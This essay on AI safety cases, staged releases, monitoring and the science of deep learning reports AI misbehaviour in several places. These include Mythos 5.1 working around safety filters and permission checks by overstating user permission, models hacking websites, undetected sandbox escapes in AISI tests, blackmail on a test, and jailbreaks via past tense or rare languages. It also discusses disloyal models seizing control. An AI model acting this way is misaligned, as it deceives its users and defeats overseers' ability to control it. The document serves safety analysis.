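No single test can establish a tiny failure rate, so developers have to combine different kinds of evidence. They can do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI. A developer first lists the outcomes it has to prevent, then argues that the model can't cause them, that controls such as monitoring would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

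A developer does not need to estimate the rate of rare failures if it can show that the model is unable to cause the harm. If a model cannot design a new pathogen even with experts helping it, it does not matter how often it would agree to try. The developer needs a safety margin on the capability, as it did before the training run, but not billions of queries without a failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains an argument of this sort. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. It also judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, so for known weapons it could not argue from inability and relied on safeguards that block such requests.

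Safety arguments based on control need evidence that the controls work. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who wants to show that an AI agent used inside the company will not leak sensitive data. A team of testers builds models that try to leak data and measures how often the controls stop them. The developer must also show that the testers tried hard enough, that the controls will work at least as well in real use, and that it has extrapolated cautiously from the test results to real use. This test is more useful than waiting for an ordinary model to misbehave, because the testers can produce as many attempts as they need.

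Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies the same approach to models that the company had already built. It considers catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning objectionable reasoning or goals inside the model. It divides this risk into misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects the model in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that each part is the product of the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

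Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of hidden misalignment, a 1% chance that a misaligned model would attempt something catastrophic, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would miss the attempt. Multiplying these gives a 0.02% risk of a catastrophic attempt that the safeguards miss. Each factor is large enough to investigate separately, so evaluators can estimate this small risk without running millions of trials.

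But the factors may be wrong together. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning without leaving a trace or choosing rare moments to act. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. In the example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has such capabilities. Suppose also that, if it has them and is misaligned, it attempts a catastrophe 10% of the time and the safeguards always miss it. The total risk then rises from 0.02% to about 0.07%, and more than 70% of it comes from that unlikely case. Butler and Finelli described this problem, in which failures that seem independent happen together.

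### What a "low" rating asserts

In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the misalignment risk from Mythos 5 "very low", after correcting a summary that mistakenly said "low". In August it changed the rating to "low". Mowshowitz reports that the claims in the Risk Report still supported "very low", but that Anthropic had become less certain. The system card for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to the incidents in hacking tests. Mythos 5 had been in use for weeks by August, so Anthropic revised a certification after release without changing the model. When it released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it still rated the risk "low".

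The rating is a judgement that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely, given the present safeguards. The Risk Report behind it considers eight routes to such harm, including sabotage of safety research, hidden weaknesses in code and a model copying itself out of the company. It leaves out honest mistakes and careless work, however serious. Misuse by people is also a separate matter. Mowshowitz thinks it odd that hacking is not among the report's core threats.

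A model can be rated "low" and still misbehave many times, because the rating concerns catastrophes. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. These cases were minor, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. They occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, but a rate of 0.01% would still mean 100,000 cases in a billion completions.

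The rating's main weakness is that it has no number attached. A 1% risk and a 0.01% risk might both reasonably count as low, but a regulator applying the break-even rule would act very differently on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the verdict but describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then judging by "vibes". Discussing the August report, Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic lists particular dangers, shows that it has dealt with each, and infers that it has dealt with danger in general. A surprising failure would probably not be on the list.

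Anthropic also argues that a model planning a catastrophe would have to think about it so much that monitors would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz replies that the company failed to notice its models hacking real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through old transcripts. The Risk Report lists the possibility that models suspect they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or inclinations change suddenly with scale. None of this shows that "low" is wrong, but "low" is an informed opinion from the people with the best access to the evidence, not a measured failure rate.

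### Releasing in stages

A developer can avoid predicting the failure rate over billions of queries if it releases the model gradually. Suppose it has run 3 million tests without a failure. In the first week it admits enough users to send 3 million queries, and it doubles the number of queries every week as long as nothing goes wrong. In the twelfth week the model answers 6.1 billion queries, or nearly 900 million a day.

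Before each week begins, the model has handled exactly as many queries without failure as it will receive that week. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the expected number of failures that week is at most about three. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance of no failures. That chance never improves, but the expected number of failures stays small while the number of users grows two-thousandfold. The table compares this gradual rollout with opening the model to a billion queries a day immediately.

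| True failure rate | Expected failures in the first week of a full launch | Week by which a staged release has probably seen a failure | Expected failures by the end of that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 7,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 million | 700 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 100 million | 70 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 7 | 8 | 0.8 |

In the worst case in the table, the developer would find the problem after about three failures instead of thousands. It could then withdraw the model, repair it and start again. But the repaired model is a different model, so its clean record would not include the time before the repair.

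The savings depend on monitoring. If the developer notices only one failure in ten, about ten will happen before it notices any. Delay also lets failures accumulate quickly when use doubles every week. At a failure rate of one in 100 million, a developer who takes two extra weeks to recognise the problem will have about four failures instead of one. Jones and colleagues suggest getting an earlier warning by continuing to measure the elicitation probabilities of real queries and refitting the line as new queries arrive. The developer might then see the riskiest queries approaching the danger level before any of them causes a failure.

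Models are becoming harder to monitor. AISI had models try to escape from a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by the pre-release Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of episodes, so about 16% of all episodes ended in an undetected escape. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties on which monitoring depends are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

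Developers already stage releases by type of user as well as by number. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky biology and hacking requests. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which permits more of them. In September, Anthropic offered the looser biology safeguards to vetted users of Mythos 5.1 and planned to add looser hacking safeguards soon. By November it had expanded both programmes. A developer can also start with strict filters and relax them later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a wider safety margin against attempts to bypass the filters, which is temporary while the company works on blocking fewer harmless requests.

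However, early users may not resemble later ones. A thousand vetted biologists will send few of the queries that a determined criminal would, so a clean record with them is weak evidence that the model is safe to release to the public. Use inside the company is not always a safe first stage either. The Risk Report treats catastrophic harm as less likely from outside use than from internal use, where a model may work on the company's own code and research. A model could also behave well until it is important enough to gain from misbehaving, in which case the early stages would reveal no problem. Staged deployment also cannot help with a harm so large that even one instance is unacceptable, which some people consider a central difficulty in AI safety.

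### Releases that cannot be staged

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up most of these advantages. Anyone can copy the file, so the developer can't limit the number of users, see what they do or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. Users can also remove the safeguards with a little extra training, so the certification has to cover every modified version anyone makes, for as long as copies exist.

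The developer could first run the model on its own computers and publish the parameters later. After twelve weeks on the schedule above without a failure, it would have a record of about 12 billion queries, enough to bound the failure rate at one in 4 billion. That bound would cover the hosted model with its filters in place, but not a copy whose owner has removed the filters and is trying to cause harm. For those copies, the developer would need an argument from inability, tested on versions that it had stripped of safeguards and trained for the dangerous task. Even then, the conclusion might not last, because better post-training can make an old model more capable years after its release.

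Theft of a model's parameters has the same effect as publishing them, except that the developer doesn't choose when it happens. A company that assumes it can monitor or withdraw a private model is therefore relying on its security. The problem is milder when a manufacturer installs a model on devices that rarely connect to the internet, but it may still learn of failures late and be unable to replace the model quickly. It can sell a thousand devices before it sells a million, but it should increase sales only as fast as reports come back from the devices already in use.

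## The argument that partial understanding is enough for some decisions

Developers and regulators could wait for a mature theory of deep learning before they base any safety decision on predictions about training. The case for not waiting has four premises:

1. Decisions differ in how reliable a prediction they need.
2. Known regularities, such as scaling laws, are reliable enough for some decisions.
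3. Some of those decisions matter for safety.
4. Relying on regularities for those decisions doesn't make the harder ones worse.

If all four premises are true, people should use the regularities for decisions where they are good enough, but the argument doesn't justify trusting them for other decisions.

### Decisions that depend on each other

Choosing a learning rate tolerates more error than certifying a model. The best objection to treating the two decisions separately is that the first can affect the second. In the earlier example of four models, careless tuning led to a forecast that a model would reach a loss of 2.26, when it could have reached 2.11. If a company's leaders use that forecast to judge whether the next run is safe, the learning rate has to be accurate enough for that decision.

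This is a good reason to count all the harm a mistake could do, including harm that appears later, but mistakes still do more harm in some decisions than in others. Engineers can accept rough tuning when they only want a usable model, then retune the small models more carefully before anyone uses those models' losses in a safety forecast. People who disagree about the first premise mostly disagree about how much harm a mistake would do, and they can often settle this by tracing who will use the prediction.

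### What a perfect forecast of loss would settle

Suppose engineers had a program that took a full description of a planned training run and returned its exact pretraining loss. Even this program, which is better than anything scaling-law research could ever produce, would settle only one of the four decisions and half of another.

Engineers could choose the pretraining settings by running the program on thousands of combinations of hyperparameters and using the one with the lowest predicted loss. In post-training, they would need another way to choose settings, because loss can be a poor guide to how well a model behaves.

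A regulator setting a compute threshold could use the program to calculate how much compute each published training method needs to reach a given loss, and so measure efficiency gains exactly. But the program couldn't forecast the gains of the next two years, because nobody can describe methods that haven't been invented yet. It also wouldn't show at what loss a model becomes dangerous.

If developers could predict loss exactly, leaders deciding whether to continue a training run would know that any deviation from the prediction meant a fault. They still wouldn't know whether the finished model would be dangerous, because models with about the same loss can have very different abilities, as GPT-4o and o3 did.

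The program would be no use at all for certification, because testers can simply measure the finished model's loss.

Averaging causes much of the trouble. A forecast of every token's probability would show how the model responds to any text, but the average loss leaves out nearly all of this information. Suppose a test text has a million tokens, including a user's request for help with a weapon and the first token of a refusal. One model gives that token a probability of one half, and another gives it a probability of almost one. Their losses on that token differ by 0.69, which changes the average loss by only 0.0000007.

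A more detailed forecast might be more useful than a more accurate one. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which overall loss fell smoothly while particular skills improved suddenly. The researchers found these improvements when they split the loss by type of text.

The thought experiment supports the second premise for setting hyperparameters and for checking that a run is on course. An opponent can still object that nobody knows where a regularity stops holding. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares (2023) complains that modern AI engineers build enormous networks without trying to understand minds. A commenter defending Soares compares machine learning to ancient cooking and medicine, which had some useful rules of thumb but could explain little about why they worked.

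The comparison is good, but it partly supports the second premise. Cooks baked good bread for thousands of years without chemistry, because a bad loaf does little harm and anyone can tell when one is bad. Physicians went on bleeding patients for about as long, because they couldn't easily tell whether the treatment had helped. Choosing hyperparameters is more like baking, and certification is more like medicine. Engineers can investigate whether a scaling law will hold for the next run by first doing a trial run a hundredth of its size.

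### Whether the easier decisions matter for safety

The third premise is harder to defend, because much of what researchers can predict seems to have little to do with danger. *Quick paper review* responds to a paper in which Simon and colleagues predict a scientific theory of deep learning. It finds their case that such a theory will exist stronger than their case that it will be useful. According to the review, research on learning mechanics has mostly explained results that people already knew and led to more research of the same kind. Rules for scaling hyperparameters, such as μP, are the notable exception, but researchers could have found these by experiment or with toy models.

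The review also points out that learning mechanics doesn't try to recover the algorithms inside any particular network, so it can't be used to audit one rigorously. Its supporters more or less agree. In Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, an interview about the theory, they describe it as closer to hyperparameters and the training process than to meaning. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. Someone worried that a model is lying would probably start with the last two fields.

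Simon and colleagues argue that governments will probably need to regulate AI and will find it difficult to regulate something that nobody can describe clearly. A theory could help by identifying the variables that matter. Legislators chose training compute partly because they could estimate it early. With a theory, they might learn when compute stops being a useful guide or what to measure instead. The thresholds now in law rely on a rough empirical relationship between compute and capability, and learning mechanics has not yet supplied a better one.

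One commenter on the review considers deep learning theory fairly impressive, and takes its failure to connect with the largest models as evidence that researchers need a theory of data. Simon and colleagues think the field needs to explain both the structure in data and how a network learns it. Anthropic's experiments with alignment data suggest that explaining the structure in data would be valuable for safety, since the kind of data mattered far more in those experiments than the amount.

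Biderman and colleagues offer the best support for the third premise, because the benefits they describe don't depend on a finished theory. They point to research on memorisation, which happens when a model learns passages of its training text word for word. Researchers predicted what a large model would memorise more accurately from partly trained versions of it than from smaller, fully trained models. If a model is starting to memorise private information, developers could change the data before training finishes. The method isn't yet good enough to identify exactly which passages a model will memorise, but even a rough warning could help protect people's privacy.

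Much of this dispute is about which decisions count as safety decisions. If only auditing a finished model counts, the regularities contribute little and the third premise is close to false. If safety decisions also include choosing which developers must report to a government, or stopping a training run that has gone wrong, partial knowledge is already useful. The broader definition is more sensible, because a regulator can't ask for an audit of a model it doesn't know exists.

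### Whether understanding arrives too late

Soares's more fundamental objection to the third premise is that a science of AI would make systems more powerful long before it made them safe. He expects that anyone who could see how a language model works would find a mess of coincidences and improvised tricks. Researchers would have to untangle it before they could direct the model toward a chosen goal, and the untangled model would also reason faster and make fewer mistakes. Wasteful parts are probably easier to spot than misdirected goals, so capabilities would improve first and safety research would always lag behind.

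There is weak evidence for this. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses H3, a language model design that drew on interpretability research into how models continue patterns in text. It concludes that H3 probably won't speed up AI much, but that there is truth in the general argument. A reply to it argues that the example should hardly change anyone's mind, because nearly all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks eventually lose to simpler designs trained at larger scale. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate distant words, is one of the few exceptions.

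Soares's objection applies more clearly to research on hyperparameters, which people do mainly to get better models for the same money. In the most ambitious transfer experiment described earlier, tuning separate settings for each part of the network made training 27% faster. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that gain equals about two months of progress. This is a real drawback, but the speedup happens only once, and large companies would probably do much of this research anyway. In return, better tuning removes a distortion from the curves people use to forecast the next model.

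Understanding also comes in different kinds. Researchers might learn enough to predict that a network will behave well in new situations without learning enough to rewrite it as an efficient machine. If they find something that would mainly help to build stronger models, they can show it to a few trusted colleagues before deciding whether to publish. They can't take back a published finding, so that decision deserves caution even when the finding looks minor.

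Soares and the defenders of partial understanding disagree about the order in which the benefits will arrive and about how much harm faster progress would do. Experience so far doesn't settle the question of order. Interpretability has contributed little to capability, but that may be because it isn't yet good enough to contribute much to anything.

### Whether institutions can tell good evidence from bad

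A company that can forecast its models' loss to within a fraction of a percent appears to understand its models. Regulators and customers may then trust its claims about safety, even though the forecast has almost nothing to do with safety. If so, success with the easier decisions would make the harder ones worse, and the fourth premise would be false.

Soares's second obstacle explains why such misplaced trust would be hard to correct. Soares imagines that the world has halted progress in AI and that officials must decide who may continue. They could perhaps do this tolerably well if AI were a mature science. Several teams would then have shown that they could hand-write programs that do parts of what trained networks do, and could predict strange failures before seeing them. The teams would have competing theories of what happens in larger models, and officials could listen to the scientific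 consensus.

Soares expects the officials to face something more like a circus. One company says that its model rarely uses offensive language, another that its tests show the model can't yet deceive people, and a third that its AI systems will report each other for misbehaving. Officials can't tell which of these claims matter. The companies that want to go ahead have money and status, and an official who can't say what is missing will find it hard to keep refusing them.

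Prediction evaluations, in which developers forecast test results before anyone runs the tests, are a partial answer. Officials can check a developer's record without understanding the model, as they can check a weather forecaster's record without knowing physics. Soares also counts predicting strange failures in advance as a sign of real understanding, so a developer who could do it repeatedly would have earned some trust. But officials can only score predictions of events that happen often enough to count, so they can't score the forecast they most need to judge, which is that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Given a rating such as Anthropic's "low" risk of catastrophic misalignment, they are in roughly the position Soares describes.

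*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns that safety cases risk becoming detached from the understanding that responsible decisions require. A decision-maker needs to understand the decision itself, how people have framed it, the system in the setting where it will operate, and the reasons for considering the system safe enough. The paper therefore explores how to let others assess that understanding.

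This would be a good defence against misplaced trust. A company would have to explain how much people can learn from its loss forecast about the system it wants to release, which is very little. The fourth premise is therefore true only if institutions keep track of what each regularity predicts and don't accept it as evidence of anything else. Whether they will is an empirical question about institutions that researchers can't answer by improving the curves.

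### The first attempt that counts

Soares's third obstacle would remain even if officials could recognise good science. At some point, an AI system will be able to do research by itself and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else if it chooses to. Its developers will then be relying on a theory that nobody has tested in that situation and that has to work the first time.

Soares compares this to choosing a dictator. A country might first make Bob the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the position. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he will do with an army. Developers can try to make laboratory conditions resemble real ones, but they need a theory of how the model thinks to know whether the resemblance is close enough.

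A theory can also do well everywhere people have tested it and fail somewhere else. Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by less than one part in a billion for a satellite in low orbit, but at half the speed of light, the true momentum is 15% larger than the formula gives. Before Einstein, astronomers had only hints of a problem, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

But Soares adds that Newtonian mechanics is fine for putting a satellite into orbit, and gives this as a reason to attempt the least ambitious task that would be enough. This applies the argument's first two premises to physics. Soares and the argument's defenders agree that an imperfect theory can be good enough for a modest task, but they disagree about whether people will stop at modest tasks.

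The usual reply to the third obstacle is that developers can make their decisions reversible. They can pause a training run, return to an earlier checkpoint or release a model in stages, so no single attempt has to be perfect. This works well for ordinary faults, but it works for a disloyal model only if signs of disloyalty would appear early.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is disloyal, meaning that it would seize control if it had a real opportunity. The developer releases it in ten stages that offer no such opportunity. A loyal model shows no problems at any stage. The table shows how much the developer learns from seeing no problems, depending on how often a disloyal model would give itself away.

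| Chance that a disloyal model reveals itself at each stage | Chance that the model is disloyal after ten clean stages |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 0% | 5% |

In the last row, the developer has learned nothing and might still learn nothing after a thousand more stages. Testers can try to avoid this by creating fake opportunities to seize control. But a model that suspects a trick will behave well, and a weaker model that falls for the trick may be a poor guide to a stronger model that wouldn't. Alternatively, developers could have several AI systems watch each other so that none can gain a decisive advantage. That arrangement would also have to work the first time, and it would fail if the systems cooperated.

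Developers can no longer rely on reversing a decision once the model can hide the problem or prevent the correction. They also can't rely on it once they publish the parameters, a thief copies them, or a single failure would do unacceptable harm. Before that point, engineers can learn from mistakes much as they do in other industries. People disagree about where that point lies, which is a factual matter that nobody can yet measure well.

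### Steam engines and the limits of tinkering

A third group of researchers accepts that partial understanding has been enough so far but expects it to fail as AI becomes more capable. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that alignment will require understanding how training data shapes a model's internal structure and how that structure determines the model's behaviour in new situations.

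They support this with the history of the steam engine. Engineers improved early engines by trial and error. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Hoogland describes an explosion at Norwich in 1817, when too much pressure in a boat's boiler killed ten people. A British parliamentary committee investigated and recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, wrought iron instead of cast iron, and more research. Scientists worked out thermodynamics over the following decades, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say this deeper theory became necessary for safety as engineers pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures.

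The boiler story supports both sides. The committee wrote sensible safety rules before the theory was developed. Inspectors could learn what pressure a boiler would withstand by testing it, without knowing what heat is. But they could test it at the pressure it would bear in use, and inspection didn't change how it behaved. Even a very deadly explosion was a local disaster, so engineers elsewhere could learn from it. These conditions may not hold for a very capable AI. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that engineers could not operate modern nuclear reactors safely without deep theoretical knowledge, and a reactor may be the closer comparison for such an AI.

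They have a mathematical reason for concern as well as a historical one. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently in situations that the data didn't cover. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, suggests that training may even favour a solution that fits the data slightly worse. The theory describes an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the parameters by how well it explains the data. For each type of solution, the learner in effect calculates a quantity called free energy:

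F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss, and λ measures how complex the solution is. Learning favors the solution with the lower F. The first term grows faster with n than the second, so the more accurate solution is eventually favored, but a simpler, less accurate one can be favored when data is limited.

Suppose one solution follows the developer's intentions and another uses a crude shortcut. The shortcut's loss is 0.001 higher, but its λ is 50 lower.

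- With 100,000 examples, the shortcut's extra loss costs it 100, but its simplicity saves it 576, so the learner prefers the shortcut.
- With 1 million examples, the extra loss costs 1,000 and the simplicity saves 691, so the learner prefers the intended solution.

The change happens at about 670,000 examples. A developer with fewer examples would get the shortcut, even though the data favours the intended behaviour. The difference in loss is also far too small to detect with a forecast accurate to 1%.

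Real training doesn't work like the idealised learner, so this shows only that the problem is possible. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment that gives it some support. Small networks learning to solve a regression problem first approached a simple, general solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. A preference for simplicity favoured the more general solution here, so it isn't always bad for safety. It becomes a problem when the behaviour developers want is more complicated than a shortcut that usually looks the same.

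Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hope eventually to read a model's structure from its parameters, and to choose data that produces the structure they want. One serious difficulty they acknowledge is that reinforcement learning makes the theory harder, because the model's own actions help to determine the data it learns from. Another is that it is quite plausible that nobody can achieve the degree of understanding that safety requires. If so, their argument is a reason not to build the most capable systems, as well as a reason to fund more research.

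Their position is compatible with all four premises, as long as the decisions concern systems below the level where testing stops working. They disagree with optimists mainly about how soon AI will reach that level. They don't say where it is, so a developer who accepts their argument still can't tell from it whether the next model is too capable for trial and error.

### Correcting finished models

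Other people think a science of training is unnecessary at any level of capability, because developers can test finished models and fix whatever is wrong with them. This approach has produced every assistant now in use. It is also faster than waiting for a theory while companies keep releasing models.

Biderman and colleagues call this attitude "fix it in post", after film-makers' habit of leaving problems for editing. They agree that short-term fixes are often necessary but argue that such fixes are fragile. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men in response to prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias unchanged. Safety training can be similarly superficial. People have got around it by putting a dangerous request in the past tense or in a language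 with little training data, and further training on harmless examples can weaken it.

The pragmatists also have some good evidence. Anthropic's researchers eliminated blackmail on their test by trying different kinds of training data, without a theory of why some worked better than others. But this depended on being able to observe the bad behaviour.

Supporters of a broad science of deep learning concentrate on deception that nobody can observe. Suppose that one model is honest, and a model a hundred times larger only pretends to be. The larger model would pass every behavioural test, so testing wouldn't reveal the difference. If developers could predict when deception is likely to appear, they would have a warning before they trained the larger model. They wouldn't need a mathematical theory for this, since a verbal one that made good predictions would be enough. Physicists can estimate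 the force of a nuclear explosion without setting one off, and AI developers would be in a much better position if they could do something comparable.

Sceptics reply that this research is too slow and that plenty of people are already doing it. Academics have spent many years studying why neural networks work, and several of the main questions remain open. The research could also help people build stronger models, as Soares fears. Supporters answer that neural networks perform so well that most of the field has little incentive to understand them, and so many easy questions remain unexplored. This disagreement is largely about how researchers should use their time, and someone could think the research is a poor use of it while accepting that it would be valuable if it succeeded.

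AI systems might change that calculation by doing much of the research. *Giving AIs safe motivations* takes a middle position, expecting safe motivations to require significant scientific progress but hoping that AI labour will greatly accelerate it. Simon and colleagues think that people should keep developing theory even so, because humans will have to oversee AI systems unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and a theory that humans can follow would help with that oversight. Handing over the research also poses a practical problem, because it is much harder to check whether a new theory of alignment is right than whether a new method has raised a benchmark score. AI systems could therefore speed up capability research more than safety research, and leave people with more and more theories that they can't judge.
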